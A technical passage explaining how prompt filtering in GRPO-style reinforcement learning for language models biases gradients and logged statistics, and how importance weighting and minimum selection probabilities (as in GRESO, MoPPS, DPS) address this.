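# Importance weighting and exploration floors against selection bias in prompt filtering

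## What prompt filtering is and how it biases the data

Prompt filtering means choosing which prompts to spend computation on and which to skip while a language model trains by reinforcement learning. At each training step, a program draws a batch of prompts from a fixed set called the pool. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward. Each scored response is called a rollout. For a mathematics problem, the scoring rule can compare the final answer with a known solution and award 1 or 0. For a harmful request, a classifier can award 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. An optimizer then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely, and the adjusted model responds to the next batch.

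Rollouts are slow because the model generates them one token at a time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. In the paper's own runs, the share was 49%, or 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Some of that time goes to prompts that provide no training signal, and filtering is meant to save it.

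### Groups with equal rewards

A widely used algorithm for this loop is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt the model produces a group of G rollouts, often 8 or 16, with rewards r_1 to r_G. Each rollout then receives an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of its group:

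A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The optimizer makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The reward contributes no gradient, although generating the group took as much compute as generating any other.

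Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) call such a group silent in *ThinkPrior*; other papers use the terms "zero-variance" or "degenerate". Some training objectives also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. This penalty produces a gradient even in a silent group, where only the reward signal is missing. A prompt whose group contains differing rewards is informative at that step.

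How often a prompt produces a silent group depends on p, the chance that a single rollout succeeds. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.95 and G = 8, the first term is 0.663 and the second is negligible, so about 66% of groups are silent. For the same G, this share is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 5% of the time produces silent groups as often as one it solves 95% of the time.

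One silent group is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is useless. A prompt the model always solves is certain to give a silent group, but a prompt it solves 95% of the time also gives one with probability 0.66. One silent group therefore shifts the odds between the two by a factor of only 1.5, and shifting them by a factor of 20 takes eight silent groups in a row, or 64 rollouts. Sha and colleagues also give a formula for the case where p is unknown. Under this formula, if every value of p is equally likely at the start, a group of eight has a 78% chance of being informative. After one group of eight correct answers, the chance for the next group is still 47%.

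Even so, silent groups are common. When Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts drawn uniformly from 250 competition mathematics problems, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were silent. As the model improves, the share of groups that are silent because the prompt is too easy tends to grow.

### Filtering after the rollouts

The most direct method filters prompts after computing their rewards. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced this method as dynamic sampling. The trainer draws prompts, generates a full group of responses for each, discards the silent groups and keeps drawing until the batch is full. Dynamic sampling was the last change added to the recipe, and it raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50 points.

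*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes prompt filtering for biasing training toward problems of medium difficulty, since very hard and very easy prompts rarely survive the filter. The filter does bias which prompts reach the optimizer, but most of this bias already exists in plain GRPO, because a group whose responses all get the same reward adds nothing to the reward gradient even if the trainer keeps it. If the loss averages over prompts and has no KL penalty, replacing these groups with fresh informative ones makes the expected gradient larger without changing its direction.

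A stricter filter does change the direction. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) keep only groups whose pass rate falls between two thresholds, for instance 0.2 and 0.8. With 16 rollouts, this filter drops a prompt with 15 correct answers (a pass rate of 0.94), even though its rewards differ and would have produced a gradient. They justify the filter by proving that, for a given prompt with pass rate p, the distance between the starting model and the best attainable one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95 this quantity is about a fifth of its peak, which is a reason to train on such a prompt less but hardly a reason to drop it.

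With both filters, the trainer generates rollouts for every prompt it draws, including those it then discards. A prompt that gave no training signal earlier is therefore measured again whenever it is drawn. This requires extra generation. If a fraction k of drawn prompts survive the filter, the trainer has to generate about 1/k groups of rollouts for each group it uses.

### Predicting before the rollouts

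To save compute, a predictor estimates whether a prompt will be informative before the model generates any responses. Predictors differ mainly in how they use past rewards.

The simplest kind uses the prompt's own reward history. GRESO skips each prompt with a probability based on its past rewards. History Resampling, a cruder rule, records rewards during one epoch (a pass through the pool) and excludes from the next epoch every prompt whose rollouts were all correct. By the formula above, a prompt with p = 0.95 and a group of eight has a 66% chance of being excluded after a single pass.

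Another kind keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate. MoPPS, from Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, stores two numbers per prompt, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of p. After a group with s successes the update is

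α ← λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + s

β ← λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + G − s

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values and λ, between 0 and 1, fades out old evidence. To fill a batch, MoPPS draws one random value from each candidate's distribution and takes the prompts whose values lie nearest to 0.5.

The remaining kind uses learned models. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DPS, which places each prompt in one of three states: all rollouts wrong, some right, or all right. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from occasional observations, estimates how the prompt moves between those states during training. DPS then selects the prompts with the highest predicted chance of a mixed result. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits one small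 model to the reward history of the whole pool, so that the model can use similar prompts to make an estimate for a prompt with no rollouts of its own.

The savings are large. The MoPPS and DPS experiments include the same test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH dataset and scored on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Selection | Decision comes | Rollouts generated | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
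| Uniform | no filter | 737,000 | 48.57% |
| Dynamic sampling | after rollouts | 2,933,000 | 52.00% |
| MoPPS | before rollouts | 737,000 | 51.83% |
| DPS | before rollouts | 737,000 | 52.13% |

Both predictors matched dynamic sampling with a quarter of its rollouts. Mao and colleagues report 32 hours for DPS, 89 for dynamic sampling and 27 for uniform selection. The advantage depends on having some history. Sha and colleagues found that 43% of MoPPS's groups and 41% of GRESO's were silent over the first ten steps of a short run, slightly more than under uniform sampling, though these are averages over only three runs.

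### Why a wrong low score persists

A predictor that filters prompts before rollouts determines which rewards the trainer collects. When it scores a prompt low, the trainer skips the prompt, so the model generates no rollouts for it and there is no new reward to update the score. Meanwhile, training on other prompts changes the model and therefore the true value of p. At the next step, the predictor uses the same outdated record, and the trainer skips the prompt again.

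Filtering lets the trainer correct only the predictor's overestimates. If the predictor scores a prompt too high, the trainer generates a group, the group turns out silent, and the score comes down. If it scores a prompt too low, the trainer generates no rollouts that could correct the score.

In MoPPS, a single group of answers can start the loop. Before any observation, a prompt's random draw has a 20% chance of landing between 0.4 and 0.6, the range MoPPS favors. After one group of eight correct answers, the counts are α = 9 and β = 1, and the chance drops to about 1%. Yet, as shown above, the next group still has a 47% chance of being informative after such a result. The published algorithm updates the counts only for prompts in the current batch, so the fading factor λ has no effect on a prompt that stays outside it. The random draw can still select such a prompt, but this may take a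 long time when thousands of others have better odds.

Mao and colleagues describe a possible "negative feedback loop" in which rarely sampled prompts get worse predictions and are then sampled even less. DPS counters this by reducing the weight of existing evidence for every prompt at every step, whether or not the prompt was selected, so predictions for neglected prompts gradually become uncertain again. Those prompts then return to the batch when clearly informative ones run short, but DPS sets no minimum on how often this happens.

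They also tested for this damage directly on a number puzzle task. Prediction accuracy on the 256 prompts with the fewest past samples was only slightly lower than on 256 random prompts. They suggest this is because neglected prompts are mostly very easy or very hard, and so easy to classify. The result is evidence against the most alarming version of the loop, but overall accuracy is a weak test. If 95 of 100 neglected prompts are still fully solved, a predictor that labels all 100 as solved is 95% accurate but misses all five that changed.

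A model shared across prompts eases the problem too, since rewards on one prompt can update the estimate for another. The 2026 paper by Qu, Wang and colleagues proves that the best possible predictor using the whole pool's history is at least as accurate as the best one using a single prompt's history. But the shared history contains rewards only from selected prompts, so estimates for skipped prompts are extrapolations. If the filter skips a kind of prompt entirely, the history can't be used to check whether the estimates hold for it.

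### The same loop in statistics

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The standard example, in *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the observed cases are not a random sample of all defendants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes.

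Retraining on the observed cases can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, restated here in terms of loans. Suppose every applicant would repay, and nine in ten are of type −1 while the rest are of type +1. The lender's score is θ times the applicant's type, with θ anywhere from 0 to some maximum B, and the lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more. With complete data the best θ is 0, which accepts everybody. But a lender that starts at any θ above 0 accepts only type +1 and sees all of them repay. Retraining on those cases pushes θ up to B, as far from the best value as the range allows. The lender keeps rejecting nine in ten applicants, all of whom would repay, and more data from accepted applicants can't reveal the mistake.

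The example is deliberately extreme, to show how large the gap can become, but there is similar evidence from credit data. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that, under mild conditions, fixed cut-off rules learned from the output of an earlier cut-off rule are suboptimal. In its lending example, a harsh initial cut-off made the resulting rules useless.

Selective labels also distort evaluation. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new decision system with data collected under the old one. Prompt filters have a similar problem. Qu and colleagues report that MoPPS's predictions have a rank correlation above 0.5 with measured success rates, but they define the correlation over the prompts in the training batch, so the predictions could still be poor for prompts that never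 enter a batch.

Missing outcomes are much easier to observe in prompt filtering than in bail or loan decisions. A lender has to risk money to learn whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, but observing the outcome for a skipped prompt takes only one group of rollouts. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) gives a small demonstration in a related setting, where a predictor decides whether an AI agent should call a stored skill and the reward is observed only if the agent calls it. The experiment randomly overrode a share of the "skip" decisions to observe the missing rewards. On average, the larger that share, the better the predictor separated useful calls from useless ones. Differences between neighboring shares were within the noise, and the comparison did not account for the resources used by the extra calls.

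### A pool of 10,000 prompts

In a pool of 10,000 prompts, each with a group of eight rollouts, a predictor might score 5,000 prompts low. Most of these are problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The low-scoring half also includes 200 harmful requests that the model currently refuses. A classifier gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance, and all eight rollouts in the latest group for each request earned a 1. These 200 prompts are mastered, meaning that every rollout in the latest group was correct or acceptable.

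Under uniform sampling, a batch of 100 would contain on average 50 low-scored prompts, including two of the 200 harmful requests, and any given prompt would come up about once in 100 steps. A strict filter fills all 100 places from the high-scored half, so each prompt in that half comes up about once in 50 steps and low-scored prompts never come up.

The filter gives up some ordinary training signal. If every low-scored prompt had a success rate of 0.95, sampling one group for each would produce about 1,680 informative groups out of 5,000. For the 200 harmful requests, the immediate loss is probably close to nothing, since a model that refuses almost every time produces almost only silent groups. But because these requests are no longer sampled, no rollout would record it if later training weakened the refusals. Meanwhile, the training log would show a rising share of informative groups,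 which Mao and colleagues use to judge the quality of a filter's selections.

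## Choosing the quantity that must stay unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the sampling equals the quantity it should estimate, called the target. Calling a filtered batch biased or unbiased is only meaningful relative to a stated target, because the same batch can be unbiased for one target and far off for another.

Prompt filtering involves at least three quantities that may need to stay unbiased. The optimizer uses each batch to estimate the average gradient over the pool, the direction the model would move in if every prompt counted equally. Engineers use the same rollouts to report statistics about the pool, such as the pass rate on mathematics problems or the refusal rate on harmful requests. The predictor also learns from these rollouts, and it should be accurate on all the prompts it scores, including the ones it skips.

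### How unequal selection shifts an average

Suppose prompt i has a value y_i, for instance its pass rate, and enters the batch with inclusion probability π_i. Over many batches each prompt appears in proportion to π_i, so the unweighted average of the selected prompts approaches

Σ π_i y_i / Σ π_i = mean(πy) / mean(π)

Subtracting the pool average, mean(y), gives the bias:

bias = [mean(πy) − mean(π) · mean(y)] / mean(π) = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

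*Working with Response Probabilities* (Bethlehem, 2020) gives the same formula for surveys in which some people are more likely to respond than others. The bias disappears if every prompt has the same inclusion probability, or if inclusion is uncorrelated with the value. A bigger batch doesn't reduce the bias, because doubling every π_i doubles both the covariance and the mean.

In one example pool, the high-scored half has a pass rate of 50%, and the filter keeps all of it. The low-scored half has a pass rate of 95%, and the filter keeps each of its prompts with probability 0.1. The true average pass rate is 72.5%. The mean inclusion probability is 0.55, and the covariance between inclusion probability and pass rate is −0.101, so the bias is −0.101/0.55, or −18.4 percentage points, and the filtered average is about 54%.

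The same selection distorts other quantities by other amounts. Suppose each group has eight rollouts, and the predictor labels every high-scored prompt informative and every low-scored prompt silent. About 99% of groups in the high half and 34% in the low half are in fact informative, which gives:

| Quantity | Whole pool | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 72.5% | 54.1% |
| Informative groups | 66.4% | 93.3% |
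| Predictor's error rate | 17.2% | 3.8% |

The predictor's measured error rate is less than a quarter of the true one, because it makes nearly all its mistakes on prompts that rarely enter the batch.

A biased statistic can also hide a trend. Suppose a pool contains 250 harmful requests, of which the model always refuses 200 and refuses the other 50 only 60% of the time. If a filter skips the 200, the logged refusal rate is 60%, while the true rate is 92%. If later training lowers refusals on the 200 requests to 80%, the true rate falls to 76%, but the logged rate stays at 60%. An engineer who knew the original bias and added 32 points back would still estimate 92% and miss the decline.

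Survey researchers usually face a harder version of this problem, since they don't know anyone's chance of responding. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, note that the correlation between selection and outcome can't be worked out from the selected sample alone. They also show that with a correlation of only 0.005, a sample of 3 million people from a population of 300 million is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If no prompt's inclusion probability is zero, a prompt filter can do better, because a program sets these probabilities and can record them.

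### The gradient that GRPO averages

For the gradient, y_i is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and the bias formula applies to each entry. A filter's effect on the average depends on what each prompt contributes.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and a prompt has success probability p. Write ∇p for the gradient of p, the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest. If m of the G rollouts succeed, each correct response has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one has −√(m/(G − m)). The log-probability gradient of a response averages ∇p/p over correct responses and −∇p/(1 − p) over wrong ones. Multiplying and adding up gives the expected contribution of a group with m successes:

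√(m(G − m)) / (G · p(1 − p)) · ∇p

This is zero when m is 0 or G, the silent cases. Averaging over m gives ∇p multiplied by a weight κ(p). For groups of eight, κ is 1.86 at p = 0.5 and 2.47 at p = 0.95. As groups grow, κ(p) approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p).

Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO approximately maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts, where p is a prompt's pass rate. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each response by its raw reward, maximizes the average of p itself. So even under uniform sampling, the expected GRPO gradient is not the gradient of the mean pass rate. A team that calls its gradient "unbiased" has to say which of these it means. Below, the gradient target is the average GRPO gradient over the pool, because the trainer would compute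 that without a filter.

(The weight κ rises toward both ends of the range, which may seem to contradict the usual remark that GRPO concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. Both are true. For a given difference between the gradients of correct and wrong responses, ∇p shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), and this outweighs the rise in κ.)

### When filtering leaves the direction alone

Dynamic sampling scales up the expected gradient without changing its direction, because the uninformative groups it discards would have added nothing to the sum. If a fraction k of groups are informative, a trainer that draws prompts uniformly needs B/k draws on average to collect B informative groups. By Wald's identity, the expected sum over a random number of independent draws is the expected number of draws times the average per draw, which here is B/k times the average gradient over the pool. Dividing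 by the batch size B gives the average pool gradient divided by k.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves this as part of a more general result. In the example pool k is 0.66, so the step is 1.5 times as long and points the same way. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, cancel much of the extra length. The proof assumes independent draws, so the result holds only approximately for a trainer that works through a shuffled pool once per epoch.

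Discarding silent groups biases the reported pass rate. A prompt with p = 0.95 succeeds in only 85% of the rollouts in its informative groups, because the filter removes every group in which all rollouts succeed. Across the example pool, the groups that dynamic sampling keeps have an average pass rate of 59%, while the true average is 72.5%. The same filter can therefore preserve the gradient's direction but bias the logged pass rate, unless the trainer records rewards before discarding any groups.

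Skipping a prompt based on a prediction is different, because no one has observed whether its group is informative. In the example, 34% of the groups that the filter skips in the low half would have been informative. The low half supplies 25% of the informative groups under uniform sampling, with or without dynamic sampling, but 3% under the predictive filter. The gradient bias is Cov(π, g)/mean(π), where g is each prompt's expected gradient. For a skipped prompt, g is exactly zero only if the model always succeeds or always fails.

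The pass-rate thresholds of Bae and colleagues also change the direction of the expected gradient, because they discard some groups with nonzero gradients. With eight rollouts and thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the trainer keeps groups with two to six correct answers and drops those with one or seven. This reduces the expected contribution of a prompt by about 4% at p = 0.5 and by 79% at p = 0.95, where most groups with nonzero gradients contain exactly one wrong answer.

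### Penalties that act on silent groups

All of this concerns the reward gradient. A KL penalty still acts on silent groups, a qualification that *ExTra* (2026) attaches to its proof that their reward gradient is zero. Let β be the strength of that penalty and K its average gradient over the pool. Without a filter, the expected update is g − βK, where g is the average reward gradient. With dynamic sampling it becomes

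g/k − βK′

where K′ averages the penalty's gradient over informative groups only. Two things have changed. In the example pool the reward gradient is 1.5 times as large relative to the penalty, as if someone had lowered β by a third. K′ also underrepresents the low half, whose groups are about a third as likely to survive as those in the high half.

The second change matters most for mastered prompts, where the KL penalty may be the only thing acting on the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides direct evidence from 190 mathematics problems that a model either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update, so the problems mainly limited how far the model drifted. A filter that drops such prompts also removes this limit on drift.

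Many recent trainers avoid the issue by omitting the KL penalty. *LEEPS* (2026), another prompt-sampling method, sets β to zero. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied responses, raises the same problem. The runs in *Reinforce-Ada* had no KL penalty but included an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001, so their silent groups still contributed something, though probably very little.

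Some trainers subtract the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. Eight correct responses then have slightly different rewards, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the advantages are of ordinary size however small β is. For these trainers, the definition of "silent" must specify whether it uses the reward before or after the subtraction, because a group that looks silent before it can produce a full-sized gradient after it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies a related fault in this design: the penalty is multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so its strength varies across prompts. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

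### A sampler as an objective

A filter that favors some pass rates over others doesn't just add error to the gradient. It makes the trainer maximize something else. Suppose a prompt with success probability p has inclusion probability w(p), and the sampler stays fixed during the update. The expected update is then proportional to

Σ w(p_i) κ(p_i) ∇p_i

Let F be a function whose derivative is w(p)·κ(p). By the chain rule, the gradient of F(p_i) is w(p_i)κ(p_i)∇p_i, so the sum of these terms is the gradient of Σ F(p_i). Okonkwo and colleagues summarize this as every sampler is an objective. With uniform sampling, w is constant and F is the arcsine objective of Davis and Recht. With a filter that prefers medium pass rates, F is steep at those rates and flatter near 0 and 1.

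*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) studies agents that learn from stored experience. It proves that sampling examples in proportion to their error and minimizing the absolute error gives the same expected gradient direction as sampling uniformly and minimizing the squared error.

In practice w depends on the predictor's estimate of p, which may be old. The implied objective therefore shifts from step to step with the predictor's records, which makes it a poor goal. Two prompts with the same true pass rate can have very different weights because the trainer last measured them at different times.

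A different objective may not lead to a different model. Davis and Recht point out that if a model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, then solving every prompt every time maximizes any increasing function of p. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which produce similar results with enough data, and they see no reason to prefer any other function over p itself.

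This is reassuring only if F keeps rising all the way to p = 1. If a filter never selects prompts with a pass rate above 0.8, F is flat above that point, and a model that solves a prompt 80% of the time scores as well as one that always solves it. If the filter keeps such prompts with probability 0.1, F still rises there, at a tenth of its unfiltered slope, and its maximum stays at p = 1. This is a good argument for never letting an inclusion probability reach zero. It is less helpful for choosing how large the probability should be, because real training stops well short of the maximum and the slopes determine what the model learns first.

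Selection can also change the best possible behavior even with full coverage. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes this problem for agents trained on an adaptive curriculum of simulated environments. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) limits the harm, when the curriculum still covers everything, to cases where the agent can't infer some relevant fact from what it has observed. A comparable prompt would be a question with two plausible readings, where the answer key sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. The best answer depends on how often the key follows each reading, and a filter that mostly keeps prompts keyed to one of them teaches the model the wrong frequency.

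### Changing the objective on purpose

Some researchers want to change the objective. *Reinforce-Ada* holds that gains in pass rate should not all count equally, because solving a problem the model usually fails is worth more than improving on one it usually solves. It replaces the mean of the pass rate p with the mean of an increasing function f(p), typically log p. With log p, the gradient is weighted by f′(p) = 1/p, so a prompt at p = 0.1 counts nine times as much as one at p = 0.9.

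The trainer can apply that weight by multiplying each prompt's gradient by it or by generating more rollouts for hard prompts. Multiplying the gradient often has no effect on a hard prompt, because a small group often contains no correct answer and so its gradient is zero. One version of the method instead generates rollouts until it has a set number of correct answers. This takes 1/p rollouts per correct answer on average, which produces the desired weight without an estimate of p. Another version estimates p from past rewards and splits the weight, making the number of rollouts proportional to 1/√p and multiplying the gradient by a further 1/√p. Its estimate starts from a prior and so never reaches zero, which prevents one unlucky group from permanently eliminating a hard prompt.

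The results give only weak support to the new objective itself. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best version scored 47.6% on average, against 45.3% for GRPO with four rollouts per prompt and 47.3% with sixteen. But this version waits for both correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 1/p weight, and its training steps took 2.8 times as long as those of four-rollout GRPO. The split-weight version is the fairest test because it uses about as many samples as GRPO with eight rollouts. It scored 46.5%, while eight-rollout GRPO scored 46.1%.

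*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests the objective more directly, by keeping sampling uniform and changing only the weights. Its Linear-R weight is the same 1/p, and its Sqrt-R weight is 1/(p√(1 − p)). The table gives the weight on ∇p under several objectives. Only the ratios within a row matter.

| Objective | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
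|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Log objective (Linear-R) | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Sqrt-R | 20.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| GRPO, prompts above 0.8 kept with probability 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.46 |

A 3-billion-parameter base model started at about 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Training with weights that favor hard prompts raised its accuracy to about 80%, while GRPO and the other symmetric weights stopped near 74%. The curves separated only after 150 to 200 steps, when the remaining failures were concentrated in prompts to which GRPO gives almost no weight. The gain was slight on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy also started very low. The choice of weights made no visible difference in two further experiments, where the model had already learned to reason from worked examples.

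To explain this, they model a single prompt whose pass rate p grows at a speed proportional to p(1 − p) times the weight, with the total weight fixed between the starting and final pass rates. GRPO's weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)), minimizes the number of updates. If finding a success takes about 1/p rollouts, Sqrt-R minimizes the number of rollouts. Favoring hard prompts therefore helps when successes are rare, which fits the experiments.

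These weights also change which groups contribute no gradient. Under Linear-R, every response in an all-wrong group has an advantage of −1, so the optimizer lowers the probability of all of them. When Heckel and colleagues set the gradient of all-wrong groups to zero in a related scheme, performance dropped. In the grade-school experiment, though, all-wrong groups were so common at first that they dominated the gradient, and the trainer had to ignore them for the first 50 or 100 steps. Dynamic sampling would discard these groups along with their gradient, so it is no longer neutral with this optimizer.

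Both proposals give hard prompts more weight, but neither is a reason to skip easy ones. A filter aimed at p = 0.5 removes both easy and hard prompts, so a team can't defend it by citing research on hard-prompt weighting.

### When the pool is the wrong target

Every pool reflects choices about which problems to include. *Reinforce-Ada* first removed problems that the base model never solved in 16 tries and those it solved more than 37.5% of the time. An unbiased average over the remaining problems therefore describes only moderately hard ones.

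Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the quantity of interest is performance on the prompts the model will face in use, which may differ from the pool in topic and difficulty. Their method, L2RR, uses a small held-out set of target prompts to learn a selection probability for each training prompt. After each update, the trainer compares each selected prompt's gradient with the gradient that would improve results on the held-out set, and raises the selection probability of prompts whose gradients point the same way. A separate penalty lowers the probability of prompts whose recent groups were all silent.

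With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L2RR averaged 50.3% on six mathematics benchmarks using 3.0 million rollouts. Dynamic sampling averaged 47.7% using 7.6 million, and GRESO averaged 47.8% using 3.3 million. Making L2RR's selection probabilities uniform, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered the average from 50.9% to 48.9% in what appear to be single runs. That drop is only a little larger than the spread between seeds, which is about 1.3 points. The held-out prompts were also drawn from the test benchmarks, a tenth of each, so the target matched the test far better than most teams could expect in deployment.

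L2RR does not fix the feedback loop that keeps wrong low scores in place. The comparison with the held-out set updates only prompts in the current batch, while the penalty for silent groups applies to every prompt at every step. A prompt with a few past silent groups therefore keeps losing probability until the trainer draws it again. Its probability stays above zero, but L2RR sets no minimum. The held-out set also has to cover everything the team cares about. If it consists of mathematics problems, harmful requests gain selection probability only by accident.

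### A rule for choosing the target

A team can tell an intended objective from a side effect of the filter by asking whether it would still want the same weighting if rollouts took no compute. A team that wants extra emphasis on hard problems, or on the topics its users ask about, would still want it, and should write that emphasis down as a target probability for each prompt or category and judge the sampler against it. A team that skips prompts at p = 0.95 only because they often produce silent groups would no longer want to skip them. Its target is still the pool, and any shift away from the pool is bias to correct, for instance by dividing each selected prompt's gradient by its inclusion probability.

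The team should choose the target for reported statistics independently of the training objective. A pass rate or refusal rate should describe a named set of prompts, either the pool or a sample of expected use. The team should compute the rate from every group it generates for a random sample of that set, including silent groups. It should also evaluate the predictor on a random sample of all the prompts the predictor scores, including rejected ones.

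## Setting a minimum selection probability for prompts and categories

Weights can correct for unequal selection only if every prompt has some chance of entering the batch, a condition that statisticians call positivity. Suppose prompt i has value y_i and inclusion probability π_i, and the trainer multiplies each selected value by 1/π_i. The average contribution of prompt i is then

π_i · (1/π_i) · y_i = y_i

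and the weighted sum is right on average. A prompt with π_i = 0 never enters the batch, so the sum falls short by y_i. No other choice of weight fixes this. Whether the model solves that prompt always or never, the trainer collects exactly the same data, and no formula applied to the data can separate the two cases.

A hard threshold violates the condition. *ReNCE* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, permanently removes a prompt from the pool once its pass rate exceeds 0.8. With groups of eight answers, a prompt is removed if at least seven are correct, so a prompt the model solves 70% of the time has a 26% chance of being removed on any one visit.

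A rule that always takes the k highest-scored prompts has the same defect, since each prompt's probability is either 1 or 0 once the scores are known. Drawing a random set of candidates first and ranking only those, as many selectors do, hardly helps. *LEEPS* draws 4,096 candidates from a pool of 17,917 prompts for each batch of 256. If a trainer took the 256 best candidates, a prompt with 2,000 higher-scored prompts in the pool could be selected only when fewer than 256 of those 2,000 were among the candidates. On average, about 457 of them would be candidates, and the chance of fewer than 256 is far below one in a billion.

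### How GRESO skips prompts

GRESO makes skipping random. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, designed it as a cheaper version of dynamic sampling. For every prompt, the trainer keeps a count z of the most recent groups in a row that were silent. When the prompt comes up again, the trainer skips it with probability

1 − p_e^z

where p_e is a base exploration rate between 0 and 1. A prompt whose latest group was informative has z = 0 and is never skipped. With p_e = 0.5, a prompt has a 50% chance of being kept after one silent group and 25% after two. A single informative group resets z to zero.

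GRESO keeps two base rates, one for prompts whose silent groups were all correct ("easy") and one for those whose silent groups were all wrong ("hard"). Both start at 50%. After each training step, the trainer compares each kind of silent group, as a share of all groups, with a target of 8.3% for easy prompts and 16.7% for hard ones. If the share is at or above the target, the base rate drops by one percentage point, and otherwise it rises by one. Zheng and colleagues gave hard prompts the higher target because an improving model is more likely to start solving them. They expected that a better split exists and left finding it to later work.

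The filter misses some silent groups, so the trainer still applies dynamic sampling to the prompts that pass, but it makes later draws smaller. If 40 places remain and 30% of the groups so far were silent, it generates 1.25 × 40/0.7, or about 71 groups, instead of the default 384.

The design is based on two measurements from an ordinary GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model. Over 90% of the prompts that were silent in a given epoch had also been silent in some earlier epoch, and about 20% of the prompts that had once been silent became informative again. The first figure is weaker evidence that silence persists than it looks, because if every prompt had an independent 50% chance of being silent in each epoch, 94% would have had at least one silent group in the previous four epochs. The second figure is the reason to skip prompts at random, because a rule that dropped every prompt after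 one silent group would lose the roughly 20% that would have become informative again.

The filter's effect is better evidence that uninformative prompts tend to stay uninformative. In training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of informative groups fell to around 20% under dynamic sampling but stayed above 70% under GRESO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GRESO cut rollout time from 155.9 hours to 65.5, a 2.4-fold speedup, and halved total training time. Across six combinations of model and dataset, GRESO's average accuracy was between 0.5 points below and 0.6 points above that of dynamic sampling, though each run's best checkpoint was chosen on the same benchmarks used to report accuracy. The conference version by Zheng and colleagues also tests models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

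### Why GRESO has no floor

GRESO technically satisfies positivity, because p_e^z is above zero whenever p_e is. But p_e^z has no positive lower bound as z grows. With p_e = 0.5, a prompt that has produced ten silent groups in a row has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being selected in each epoch.

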